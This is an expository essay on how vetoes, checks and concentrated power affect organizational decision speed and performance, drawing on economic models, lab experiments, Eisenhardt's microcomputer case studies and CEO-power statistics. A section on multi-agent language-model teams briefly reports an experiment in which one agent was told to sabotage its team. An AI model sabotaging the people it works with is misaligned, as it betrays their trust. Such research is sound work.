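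Alesina and Drazen's model gives a stronger argument for single-minded organizations than anything in Sah and Stiglitz. Delay in their model comes from conflicting aims rather than honest mistakes, and a single decision-maker who had to bear the whole cost would act immediately. They expect countries to reform sooner if their institutions make it harder for opponents to veto a program. After the First World War, Britain's dominant Conservatives stabilized the budget quickly, in ways that suited their own voters. France did not stabilize its budget until 1926, when Raymond Poincaré adopted a program much like the one he had proposed in 1924, and much of the burden fell on the working class.

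Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested this explanation on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, just after taking office, when one party held a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. These results fit the war of attrition model well, but presidential systems also did better, which does not fit well with Fukuyama's preference for parliamentary ones. The study also measured whether governments acted, and a government that acts sooner may still choose a worse or less fair program.

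Alesina and Drazen's model makes delay look especially wasteful because it assumes that the two sides cannot bargain over their shares of the cost and that waiting never improves the reform. Real organizations can bargain, and they can also set a deadline. If the chief executive will split the cost between two divisions on Friday, neither gains much by holding out. In Germany in 1923, an enabling act similarly let the government break a deadlock in the legislature by decree.

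A deadline does not help if one side fears that a temporary measure will become permanent. Andersson and Lindvall (2018) argue that this is why governments that share power respond badly to crises. The party that gains from an emergency policy cannot credibly promise to reverse it afterward, so the others may reasonably block it. A union might refuse emergency overtime for the same reason, even if it agrees that the emergency is real. Andersson and Lindvall reach a different conclusion about long-term investments, so power-sharing does not create this problem everywhere.

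Spolaore (2004), in *Adjustments in Different Government Systems*, models people who disagree about which policy instrument to use when a shock hits. If all must agree, or some can veto the choice, they may fail to respond when they should. If one of them has full control, that person changes policy too often.

### Concentrated power and variable results

In his 1991 article, Sah also conjectures that dictatorships include both the best and the worst performers among governments, because their performance depends on fewer people. The same reasoning applies to a society that divides its wealth among investment managers of varying ability, who are chosen at random and act independently. The average return is the same however many managers there are, but with only one, the result depends entirely on that person. If one manager's returns have a standard deviation of 20%, four managers with equal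 shares have a combined standard deviation of 10%, and twenty-five have one of 4%.

Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Park Chung Hee of South Korea with Idi Amin of Uganda. Sah observes that people who credit centralized power for the success of Singapore and South Korea forget that most developing countries of that period also had centralized power and did poorly. A very bad ruler may also do lasting damage. If an economy falls below some threshold, for example because it loses its credit rating, it may take many years to recover, and a later good ruler will inherit a weaker economy.

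Sah accepts that a society that gives a few people great power has more reason to choose them carefully, as imperial China did with its examinations, but argues that candidates learn to pass the tests and that nobody can foresee which abilities a country will need later. Sah and Stiglitz also argue that a single ruler can't get the benefits of diversification just by delegating. A boss who has the right to intervene is obliged to do so when things go wrong, and must gather the information to do it well, so subordinates are independent only if the boss firmly commits not to intervene.

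Sah's argument is about many people who each decide something independently, not a group whose members can veto one another. But vetoes can also make results less variable, because more proposals end in no action. In the car-seat example with equal stakes, the standard deviation of the result per design is about 0.70 with one decider and 0.54 with two required approvals. Vetoes have this effect only while inaction is safe, and in France in 1923, blocking every plan was itself risky.

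Some indirect evidence comes from *The Real Effects of Checks and Balances*, a Banque de France working paper on elections for US state governors from 1978 to 2010. When an election gave one party control of both the governorship and the legislature, firms cut investment by 3 to 5% the following year. This suggests firms worry about what an unchecked government might do, though it doesn't show that policy became more variable.

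### Which contests reward variability

Whether variable results are an advantage depends on what the contest rewards. Suppose that organizations with checks and organizations run by one person both have normally distributed results with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for those with checks and 2 for those run by one person. The organizations run by one person score above +3 about 50 times as often (6.7% of the time, against 0.13%) and below −2 about 7 times as often (15.9%, against 2.3%).

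If there are a thousand organizations of each type and only a score above +3 wins, about 67 organizations run by one person will win, compared with about one organization with checks. An organization with checks would need an average score 1.5 points higher to have the same chance of winning. If instead any organization that scores below −2 goes out of business, about 977 organizations with checks and 841 run by one person will survive the first round. After ten independent rounds, about 794 with checks and 178 run by one person will remain.

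So if concentrated power makes results more variable, it is an advantage in winner-take-all contests, while checks are an advantage in contests that punish ruin. Studies of powerful chief executives have tested that condition among firms. Many real contests combine the two types, since a company has to survive for years before it can dominate a market. If a winner-take-all round follows the ten rounds of elimination, organizations controlled by one person still win about eleven times in twelve. The chances become even after about 26 rounds of elimination. A large enough final prize can therefore favor concentrated power even where failure is common.

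*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that a contestant should prefer riskier performance if fewer than half will win, as in a patent race, which usually has one winner. If more than half will win, the contestant should prefer safer performance, as with restaurants, most of which stay open in an ordinary year. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, add that contestants in a weak position should make their results as variable as they can, and those in a strong position should do the opposite. A company that has fallen behind may therefore have good reason to drop its safety veto even if the veto improves its average decision, while the market leader has good reason to keep its own.

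### Reviewers who have their own motives

Sah and Stiglitz set aside incentives. Their evaluators differ in judgment but not in aims, so the model describes organizations with checks better than it describes pluralistic ones. Gratton and Morelli (2021), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, study politicians who want voters to think them competent. An incompetent politician proposes a bad reform because proposing nothing would reveal the incompetence. Without a veto, all of these reforms pass.

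A politician with a veto can stop some bad reforms, but may be too incompetent to tell which reforms are good. Approving a reform that visibly fails is embarrassing, while nobody learns how a vetoed reform would have turned out. Close scrutiny by voters can therefore lead incompetent politicians to veto good reforms to look careful. Gratton and Morelli conclude that checks are always worth having if nearly all politicians are competent or nearly all are incompetent. Otherwise, checks help only when voters have trouble judging results in time. By this reasoning, a veto is more useful for a policy whose effects take decades to appear than for one that voters can judge within a year.

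Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik argue that checks make politicians "cheaper to bribe" by reducing what they can gain from holding office. A well-organized elite can then buy influence it could not have afforded under a stronger ruler, so a voter who worries more about the rich than about the president might sensibly want fewer checks.

The approval models also leave out revision. In these models, an evaluator can only accept or reject a project, but when a real safety team objects to a buckle, the company usually replaces the buckle. The company loses some time but keeps the rest of the design, an outcome that the table of acceptance rates doesn't include.

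## Laboratory experiments on groups, vetoes and delay

Experiments can test whether people with a veto behave as these models assume. An experimenter can have people do the same task alone, by majority vote and by unanimous vote. Any difference in results comes from the rule, not from the kind of organization that tends to adopt it.

### Groups with a shared goal

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees are slow to act. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this belief on students, mostly from Princeton, with two computer games. In the first, an electronic urn held equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one color, and the players had to say which color. A correct answer earned 60 points, and players lost one point for each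 draw between the change and their answer.

In the second game, the students set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 periods. A lasting shock arrived at a random time, hidden among smaller temporary ones, and the students then had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Each game had 20 groups of five. The students played alone, then as a group under one voting rule, then alone again, then as a group under the other rule. Blinder and Morgan measured speed as the number of draws or periods between the change and the students' response.

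| | Alone | All groups | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn: draws before answering | 6.40 | 6.60 | 6.85 | 6.34 |
| Urn: correct answers | 84.3% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Interest rates: periods before acting | 2.45 | 2.30 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Interest rates: score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.6 |

Groups made better decisions than individuals and needed no more information. Requiring unanimity did no harm, and groups under that rule were slightly quicker in the urn game. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately, and the members of one group all agreed to decide by majority vote.

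However, these lags measure how much information arrived before a decision, not how long it took. Blinder and Morgan did not time the groups, but were "quite certain" that they took longer. The extra time hardly matters to a central bank, which waits weeks for new figures and can spend an afternoon discussing them, but it would matter a great deal to a trading desk.

The groups also gained less than the error-screening models predict. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority will be right about 97% of the time. The urn groups were right 89% of the time, probably because all five members watched the same draws and an unlucky run misled them all. A committee whose members all read the same report has the same problem.

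Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002), in *Committees versus individuals*, ran a similar interest-rate game for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics. Each member of a five-person committee voted for a rate, and the computer set the median. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, while the best possible rule, with full knowledge of the economy, would have averaged 85. Scores fell again when the students went back to playing alone, so practice does not explain the gap.

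Part of the improvement came from outvoting bad players. The committees also did slightly better than their best members had done alone (68 against 65), although the statistical evidence for this is weak. To the researchers' surprise, committees that could only see one another's votes did as well as committees that could talk. Talking seemed to help in a version where each member had private information about the timing of the shock, but only three committees played it.

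Lombardelli and colleagues confirm Blinder and Morgan's result on quality but not on speed, because they did not measure delay or test unanimity. Their result on discussion suggests that a committee can sometimes get most of the benefit of several opinions from a quick vote.

### Groups that divide money

In these games, every member of a group received the same score, so nobody could gain by holding out. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg gave 48 Oxford students a reason to disagree by having them divide £20 in groups of three. Each member proposed a split, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal had failed the vote, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again.

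Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. The average loss from first-round failures was about 26p per group under majority rule and about 60p under unanimity.

Some of this difference arises because three approvals are harder to get than two. But the students were also less willing to accept similar offers under unanimity. Theory predicts that a player will accept about 30% of the money, yet responders refused 48% of such offers under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Refusing is safer under unanimity because nobody can be left out of a deal. Under majority rule, a person who refuses may get nothing in the next round, because the other two can make a deal without them.

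Refusing was not very profitable, though. In the few cases where a refusal under unanimity led to a second round, the people who had refused an average of 28% were then offered an average of 32%. If those are shares of the money available at the time, they turned down £5.60 and were then offered £5.76, 16p more, after a delay that cost the group £2.

The veto did protect people. In the last ten periods, more than three-quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, while nearly every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30%. The game leaves out one of the main uses of a veto, stopping harmful projects, because no proposal could take money away from anyone.

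Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, made failure much more expensive by halving the money after each failed round. They also compared groups of three with groups of seven:

| First-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

When delay became more expensive, the students did not become much more accommodating. In groups of three, proposals failed about as often as when a failure cost only 10%, so first-round failures cost in total about 6% of the money under majority rule and 13% under unanimity.

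Unanimity did no more damage in larger groups than in smaller ones, contrary to what Miller and Vanberg had expected. If the six responders in a large group had decided independently and accepted as often as responders in a small one, only about 40% of proposals would have passed under unanimity, but 67% did. The likely reason is that responders tend to vote the same way, since an equal split satisfies everybody and a greedy one offends several people at once. Extra vetoes may therefore do less harm than the error-screening model implies, at least when a fair proposal is easy to recognize.

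Conflicting interests probably explain why requiring unanimity did no harm at Princeton but a good deal at Oxford. People who share a score with their group can only lose by blocking a decision they think is right, whereas people dividing money may get a larger share by blocking, as in Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition. But the Princeton groups also sat around one computer and talked, while the Oxford students sat in silence at separate screens and never learned whom they were dealing with. Some of them might have given in sooner face to face.

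Unanimity can also be the more efficient rule. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022), the size of the budget is uncertain, so a group can gain by waiting for a larger one. Under majority rule, members who fear exclusion from a later deal have a reason to settle too early. Unanimity removes that reason, and the laboratory results supported the prediction that it would waste less.

Groups seem to understand the tradeoff when they can choose their own rule. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found that groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and a bad decision would do members little harm.

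### Teams of language models

Researchers have recently run similar comparisons on teams of AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and memory. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss test questions and changed only the rule for settling on an answer. With the smaller of the two versions of Meta's Llama 3 they tested, consensus rules scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than voting on three knowledge tests. Voting scored higher on two of the three reasoning tests, by 13 points in reading comprehension and 26 points in solving murder mysteries.

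Requiring unanimous rather than majority consensus made little difference to scores, which were within 2.3 points of each other on all six tests. Blinder and Morgan's games had a similar result. Teams using consensus needed 1.42 rounds on average and teams using voting needed 3.38, but this doesn't show that consensus is faster, because the rules did not allow a vote until after the third round. Under the voting rule that let agents approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

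*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team. Each arrangement had the same overall computing budget. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The nine models were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

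| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns of reasoning | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers simply combined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers who debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator who assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus contact between peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Error spread estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. Separate agents failed 63% of the tasks and one agent failed 53%, so the 17-fold figure is not a ratio of failure rates.

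Putting one agent in charge as coordinator did not save effort compared with a debate among peers. Both kinds of team used nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks. Turns are a better measure of effort than of delay, since agents can work at the same time. The coordinator's main advantage was catching errors, which is the purpose of an internal check.

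The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator solved 63% of tasks and a single agent 35%, because the team's agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, using a coordinator lowered success from 57% to 28%. Most consistently, teams helped little or did harm when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models may therefore benefit less from teams on tasks like these.

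All the agents in a team were working toward the same goal, so Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of coordination rather than that of pluralism. Even an organization made up entirely of AI agents with a single goal would have this overhead.

Teams of agents can also fail to use their best member's knowledge. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, even when the expert was identified. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members' views, and larger teams did so more.

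The same habit protected them from sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to make the team fail, the team's performance barely dropped. A team that obeyed its expert would do better on most questions, but would have little protection if the expert tried to sabotage it.

These teams are imperfect stand-ins for human committees. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups matched their best member once they knew who it was. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that language models move toward their peers' answers more than people do. This tendency helps when the majority has the better answer but can ruin the result when it doesn't. All these comparisons also used models that are no longer the strongest available, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

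### Stakes, time and survival

The human experiments involved very little money. In the first Oxford experiment, a failed round cost each member about 67p if that period counted for payment, and only one period in fifteen did, so a refusal risked an expected loss of about 4p per person. Sessions typically lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which was too short for students to wear down an opponent, as the French parties tried to do over eighteen months in the 1920s, or to build the trust that lets colleagues settle things quickly.

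The students also represented only themselves. A union leader who accepts a pay cut has to defend it to the members and may lose the next election, so the leader may refuse a deal that both sides privately think is fair. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) comes closer to this situation by giving each of three AI representatives a constituency whose payoff it must maximize. But those constituencies are only numbers in a payoff table and cannot replace their representatives.

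Most importantly for selection, no group lost its place to a faster one. A committee at the London School of Economics that did badly in one round still played the next, and even the worst players received at least £10.

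## Case studies of fast and slow management teams

Companies in the early microcomputer industry could lose their place to a faster rival. Gavilan Computer had a technical lead and $31 million in venture capital, but delays and indecision let competitors fill its niche, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 1984. Around that time, researchers led by Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford University and Jay Bourgeois were interviewing executives at other microcomputer companies about how they made big decisions. Most scholars then believed that executives decide faster when they consult few people, consider few options, avoid conflict and leave power to the boss. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found little support for any of these beliefs.

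### How Eisenhardt timed decisions

The study covered eight companies with 50 to 500 employees. The researchers interviewed every member of each top management team, usually the chief executive and the heads of functions such as sales, finance and engineering. Two researchers attended each interview, which typically lasted 90 minutes to two hours. They asked about events and dates and combined everyone's answers into a timeline. The executives also filled in questionnaires about how much influence each of them had and how much they disagreed.

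The researchers followed one major decision at each company, except at Omicron and Triumph, where they followed two (all company names are pseudonyms). They timed each decision from its first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting. Four companies took four months or less, averaging 2.8 months. The other four took at least six months and averaged 14.

| Company | Decision | Time | Performance afterward |
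|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Form an alliance or go public | 3 months | Sales grew 25–100% a quarter |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | Under 4 months | Sales tripled |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 months | Sales rose 500% from a very low level |
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy; next product | 6 weeks each | One of two survivors in its niche |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy; which new strategy | 12 months; 6 months | Losses, then a recovery under a new chief executive |
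| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 months | Bankrupt within about a year |
| Alpha | Whether to develop an IBM-compatible product | 12 months | Stagnant sales and profits |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 months | Sales fell 30% |

### What the fast teams did differently

The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, but they relied on current information about the business rather than forecasts. They checked bookings, cash, inventory, scrap and engineering milestones daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week. The first person Triumph's new chief executive hired was a database manager to track products under development. By contrast, Omicron's chief executive had no numerical targets, and the team spent about six months forecasting technical trends. Eisenhardt suggests that executives who follow current figures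 spot problems sooner, develop their intuition and get regular practice at reacting together. Zap, for example, started looking for money because its cash model predicted a shortfall.

Fast teams also tended to consider more options, and to do so at the same time. Zap's executives negotiated with several possible partners while they looked into bank loans, venture capital and a public offering. When their preferred partner withdrew, they quickly made a deal with their second choice. Presidential's executives worked on one product option for nine months, and when it collapsed they needed another five to find a replacement. Options are easier to judge side by side, and people who have several are less attached to any one of them. Comparing options side by side was not enough by itself, since Omicron's executives did so and still took a year and a half.

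A team whose members want different things may have an advantage here, because somebody is usually ready to argue for another option. Promise's executives created that variety on purpose by sometimes proposing or supporting options they privately opposed, so that the team would discuss those options properly.

The chief executives of the fast companies took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced people, whom Eisenhardt calls counselors. Many counselors had already achieved what they wanted in their careers, so the chief executive could try out ideas on them without worrying much about their motives. Triumph had nobody suitable, so its chief executive hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow companies had no counselor. Omicron had two, but one was the youngest executive on the team, at 32, and colleagues described the other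 as "afraid of managing."

Finally, the fast teams settled related decisions together. In six weeks, Triumph's executives chose a strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases, rewrote the next year's budget and made a plan to sell the company's technology if things went badly. Omicron's executives spent a year deciding whether to change strategy without seriously discussing what the new strategy should be. Eisenhardt thinks working out the details shows sooner whether an option is practical and gives nervous executives the confidence to commit. The fast teams did this without elaborate planning; Promise, for example, summarized its strategy in three pages.

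### A voice or a veto

Eisenhardt found no relationship between a team's speed and either its general level of conflict or its conflict over the decision itself. Each executive rated the importance of ten company goals, such as profit, growth, innovation and community service, and of twelve policy areas, and estimated how often they openly disagreed with each colleague.

*Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) gives conflict scores for six of these companies and two others. Zap's executives disagreed the most about both goals and policy, and Omicron's team had the least conflict overall. Yet Zap took three months to decide and Omicron took eighteen. Omicron's scores may partly reflect a chief executive who had arrived a few months earlier.

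This is the evidence in the two studies most relevant to pluralism, because an organization whose leaders disagree about its goals is at least partly pluralistic. But these executives would all suffer if their company failed. In that respect they were more like the Princeton students who shared a score than the Oxford students who divided money.

What distinguished the fast teams was how they ended an argument. All four used a procedure that a Promise vice president called consensus with qualification:

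1. Everyone on the team gives an opinion, and the team tries to reach agreement.
2. If the team agrees, it adopts that choice.
3. If it does not, the chief executive decides, often together with the vice president responsible for that area, after taking everyone's opinion into account.

Forefront used this procedure when a major competitor entered its market. The head of sales, who was also the chief executive's counselor, raised the alarm. Some executives wanted a new product to counter the competitor's. Others preferred to extend an existing product, or objected that a new one would take engineers away from a more innovative design already in progress. They held a series of heated meetings. "The functional heads do the talking," the chief executive said. "I pull the trigger." The chief executive settled the matter at one of the meetings, although not every vice president agreed.

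This procedure can be hard to tell from ordinary consensus. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois classified the same Forefront decision as a consensus, and one vice president recalled that the chief executive spoke up once everybody "sounded like they wanted it." A team may find it easier to agree when it knows the chief executive will decide if it doesn't, so this final step may matter even when nobody uses it.

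Consensus with qualification is fast because a team that cannot agree does not have to wait for something else to break the deadlock. Executives also liked it. Most wanted to be heard but did not want to make choices outside their own areas, so they could accept losing an argument. Zap's vice president of manufacturing would have made a lot of money from a public offering, but was "satisfied just to bring the issue up" when the chief executive chose an alliance instead.

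Presidential's executives did everything by consensus, which, according to the head of research, "essentially gave everyone veto power." They argued for a year about whether to develop a product with an American partner, and stopped only when several opponents had left the company and no other option remained. Omicron's team also waited about a year for a consensus, which emerged after the main opponent, the head of marketing, left. By contrast, requiring unanimity did no harm in Blinder and Morgan's laboratory games, where holdouts gave in almost immediately.

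Concentrating power in one person did not make a company fast either. Alpha's chief executive spent most of a year working alone on an idea for an IBM-compatible computer. When he presented it, the whole team opposed it because it would stretch research and sales too thin. The annual meeting was less than a month away, so he chose a different product that nobody had seriously analyzed and, in his words, "shoved it down their throats."

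Eisenhardt found no pattern linking centralized power to speed across the eight companies. She argues that anxiety, missing information and lack of time delay autocrats as much as anyone else, and that autocrats may be worse off because people tell them less.

Forefront's executives had a voice in decisions, while Presidential's also had a veto. A voice lets executives put facts and objections to whoever decides, but a veto also lets them block the decision, so everyone else has to wait or offer something in return for their consent. An organization can find out what its members know without giving them a veto. Alpha's executives, for example, could have explained in the first week that the product would stretch them too thin, if the chief executive had asked.

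But a right to object protects people less than a veto does. If the car-seat company's safety team can only object, a chief executive determined to launch in the spring can launch anyway. Eisenhardt's cases do not show how often that would happen, because they concern decisions about strategy, products and financing. A company could use consensus with qualification for decisions like these and still give the safety team a veto over dangerous designs.

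At Zap and Forefront, the chief executive could break deadlocks but still shared power with other executives. Zap's executives rated their chief executive's influence at 7.5 on a ten-point scale, only 0.3 points above the next most powerful person. Forefront's chief executive was not the main decision-maker in any function. By contrast, Alpha's chief executive scored 9.6, 3.8 points ahead of anyone else, and dominated marketing, research, manufacturing and finance.

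### Politics under a powerful chief executive

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found that centralized power led to more internal politics, by which they mean covert ways of gaining influence, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda and lobbying in private. The four companies with the most powerful chief executives also had the most politics. Executives at the other four argued openly, sometimes insultingly, and saw little reason to use covert tactics.

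The chairman of a company that the researchers call First was one of the most powerful leaders in the study. He wanted to change the company's name, which all the other executives opposed. They thought he had dropped the idea, but he raised it again three weeks before making the final decision. The head of marketing lobbied the president, arranged for consultants to argue the case to the chairman and tried to slow the change once it was under way. Meanwhile, price wars were developing among First's distributors, who were the marketing head's responsibility. Several vice presidents also held regular "outlaw staff meetings" behind the chairman's back.

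Politics also kept people from learning what their colleagues thought. The heads of research and sales at Alpha both opposed the IBM-compatible computer, but the head of research believed the head of sales favored it. They belonged to different cliques and never joined forces. Having one person give all the orders does not make companies like Alpha and First single-minded, because the chief executive still faces a principal-agent problem and depends on subordinates who have their own aims and hide what they know.

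The causation may partly run the other way. Neutron was already weak when it hired the chief executive who centralized power. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois also point out that researchers have found a lot of politics in universities, where power is unusually dispersed, and suggest that politics may flourish at both extremes because people who cannot get anything done openly try other methods. If so, the best arrangement is to share power moderately, and some pluralistic organizations share it more widely than that.

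### Whether speed made the companies successful

The fast companies all did well after the study, while the slow ones did badly, at least until Omicron changed its chief executive. If speed had nothing to do with success, the four fastest of eight companies would also be the four most successful only one time in 70. But this is not a proper test, because Eisenhardt developed the hypothesis from the same eight companies. She herself called the evidence "tenuous", since many other things affect performance, and warned that a chief executive who decided impulsively might make fatal errors.

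The executives were also describing past events, and their companies' performance may have biased their accounts. People at a growing company may remember a bitter argument as a healthy debate, while those at a failing one may blame its troubles on a slow boss. Asking about dates and comparing several accounts reduces this problem, and the executives usually agreed about when a decision began and ended. Neutron went bankrupt after the study, so the bankruptcy can't have influenced what its executives said about their delays, but the large losses it was already making could have.

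Omicron comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its old chief executive was domineering and put off decisions. The new one shared power, paid more attention to the numbers and made decisions faster. In his first year, sales rose by 50% and the company became profitable. This fits Eisenhardt's explanation, but the new chief executive made other changes too. Companies also tend to replace their leaders when results are unusually bad, so some improvement would be likely even if the new leader did nothing useful.

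Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, had reached similar conclusions from four microcomputer companies. The successful ones had both a decisive chief executive and a powerful management team. They chose bold strategies quickly but carried them out in small, safe steps. The confirmation is weak because the study comes from the same research program and industry. Eisenhardt later wrote in *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, that the ability to make fast, good and widely supported decisions is "the cornerstone of effective strategy."

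### Larger tests of decision speed

Larger studies partly support Eisenhardt's performance claim, but mostly under particular conditions. In 1991, Judge and Miller found that fast decisions were associated with better performance only in rapidly changing environments. They also found that teams decided faster in every kind of environment when they considered many alternatives at once.

*Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Fast decision-making predicted later growth and profit, so the result does not depend on successful companies' recollections. However, the study used hypothetical choices, which executives could make without waiting for approval from other departments. Baum and Wally also found that centralization was related to performance through its connection with speed. Eisenhardt's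 finding that centralization made no difference may therefore not apply beyond her eight companies.

The chief executive's personality matters as well. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) covered 151 firms and found faster decisions where the chief executive had greater cognitive ability, used intuition, tolerated risk and was inclined to act. Differences in speed between companies may therefore partly reflect differences between their chief executives, whatever the rules for making decisions.

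Some studies link fast decisions to failure. *Managerial determinants of decision speed in new ventures* (Forbes, 2005) surveyed 98 Internet start-ups and found in an exploratory analysis that the fast deciders were more likely to close. *The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) followed one Internet start-up for 19 months. According to the summary in *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020), the start-up got caught in a cycle of faster and faster decisions that ended in bankruptcy.

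Shepherd and colleagues' own results may explain why the evidence conflicts. They asked one senior manager at each of 117 British companies how the company had made a recent strategic decision, and asked another how well it had turned out. On average, speed had no significant effect on the quality of the decision. In rapidly changing markets, faster decisions were better when resources and opportunities for growth were plentiful and worse when they were scarce.

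Their explanation is that a company in a rich market can afford to correct its mistakes, and its rivals are too busy with their own opportunities to copy it. In a hostile market, one mistake may be fatal and rivals quickly imitate any success. Eisenhardt's results fit this explanation, since demand for microcomputers was growing by at least 10% a year. But the survey's findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition eliminates slow organizations, because companies are most likely to fail in hostile markets, where speed seems to lead to worse decisions. The survey was conducted only once, relied on managers' ratings, and could not include companies that had already failed.

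*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of this research, combined 239 results from 127 studies. The average effect on performance was 0.21 for speed in making decisions, 0.22 for speed in carrying them out and 0.10 for speed in responding to competitors. The effects varied with the setting and the studies' methods. If 0.21 is a correlation, as is usual in such reviews, and decision speed and performance are both normally distributed, a company that decides faster than the median has about a 57% chance of performing better than the median.

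The similar figure for carrying out decisions matters when comparing vetoes with orders from the top. A company that saves a month by overruling its executives gains no time if they then delay the work by a month, as First's head of marketing tried to do. The low figure for responding to competitors is surprising, because the argument that fast organizations defeat slow ones depends heavily on reacting first.

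These averages measure the effect of speed, and the effect of vetoes is probably smaller. If the number of veto points in a company had a correlation of −0.3 with decision speed and affected performance only by slowing decisions, its correlation with performance would be about −0.06. A company with more veto points than the median would still have a 48% chance of performing better than the median. But a small average effect can include very large losses. Presidential, for example, spent 18 months on one product decision when the microcomputer industry was only about seven years old.

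## Statistical studies of powerful chief executives and founders

Eight microcomputer companies are too few to test Sah's conjecture that concentrated power produces both the best and the worst results. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested it on 336 large American companies in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They expected chief executives who had to compromise with colleagues to make fewer extreme decisions, good or bad.

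### Whether power makes results more variable

The data cover 1992 to 1999. Adams and colleagues could not observe who won arguments inside a company, so they looked for outward signs of power. They recorded whether the chief executive was a founder, was the only manager on the board of directors, or held the top titles, usually both chairman and president.

They estimated how much each company's shares usually moved when the stock market moved, and then measured how far each month's return was from the return expected from the market's movement. If a stock usually moves one and a half times as much as the market and the market rises 2%, the expected return is 3%. Returns of 9% and −3% are then both six percentage points off. They then checked whether these deviations, in either direction, were larger under powerful chief executives, adjusting for the company's size, age, debt, industry and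 several other characteristics.

The average deviation was 6.5 points a month. Having a founder in charge added 1.2 points, or about 18%. The other signs of power had weaker effects:

| Sign of power | Share of yearly records | Typical monthly deviation | Average return on assets | Average ratio of market value to book value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 9% | 18% larger | 1.7 points higher | 0.43 higher |
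| Only manager on the board | 29% | 5% larger | 1.2 points lower | 0.11 higher |
| Holds the top titles | 41% | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A simpler comparison shows a bigger gap. Adams and colleagues added up the signs of power at each company and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth, 69 companies in each. After subtracting the market's influence, they averaged each company's monthly returns over the whole period. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.4% across the high-power group and 0.7% across the low-power group. But this comparison does not adjust for age or size, and young, small companies tend to have more variable returns whoever runs them.

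A chief executive's power made a difference in industries where managers have a lot of discretion, such as industrial machinery, but had virtually no effect in those where they have little, such as petroleum products. This supports the explanation that the executive's own decisions cause the extra variability.

The causation could also run the other way, if companies with unstable results give more power to one person. Adams and colleagues found little sign of this. Extreme returns became more likely after a chief executive became the only manager on the board, but chief executives did not become more likely to gain that position after extreme returns. For founders, the researchers used the number of founders a company had and whether they had died before 1992, since both affect whether a founder can still be in charge. The estimated effect of a founder on the standard deviation of monthly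 returns then rose from 2.1 points to 8.9. The average standard deviation was only 9.4 points, so a founder would nearly double it, which is hard to believe. Companies whose founders have died probably also differ in other ways.

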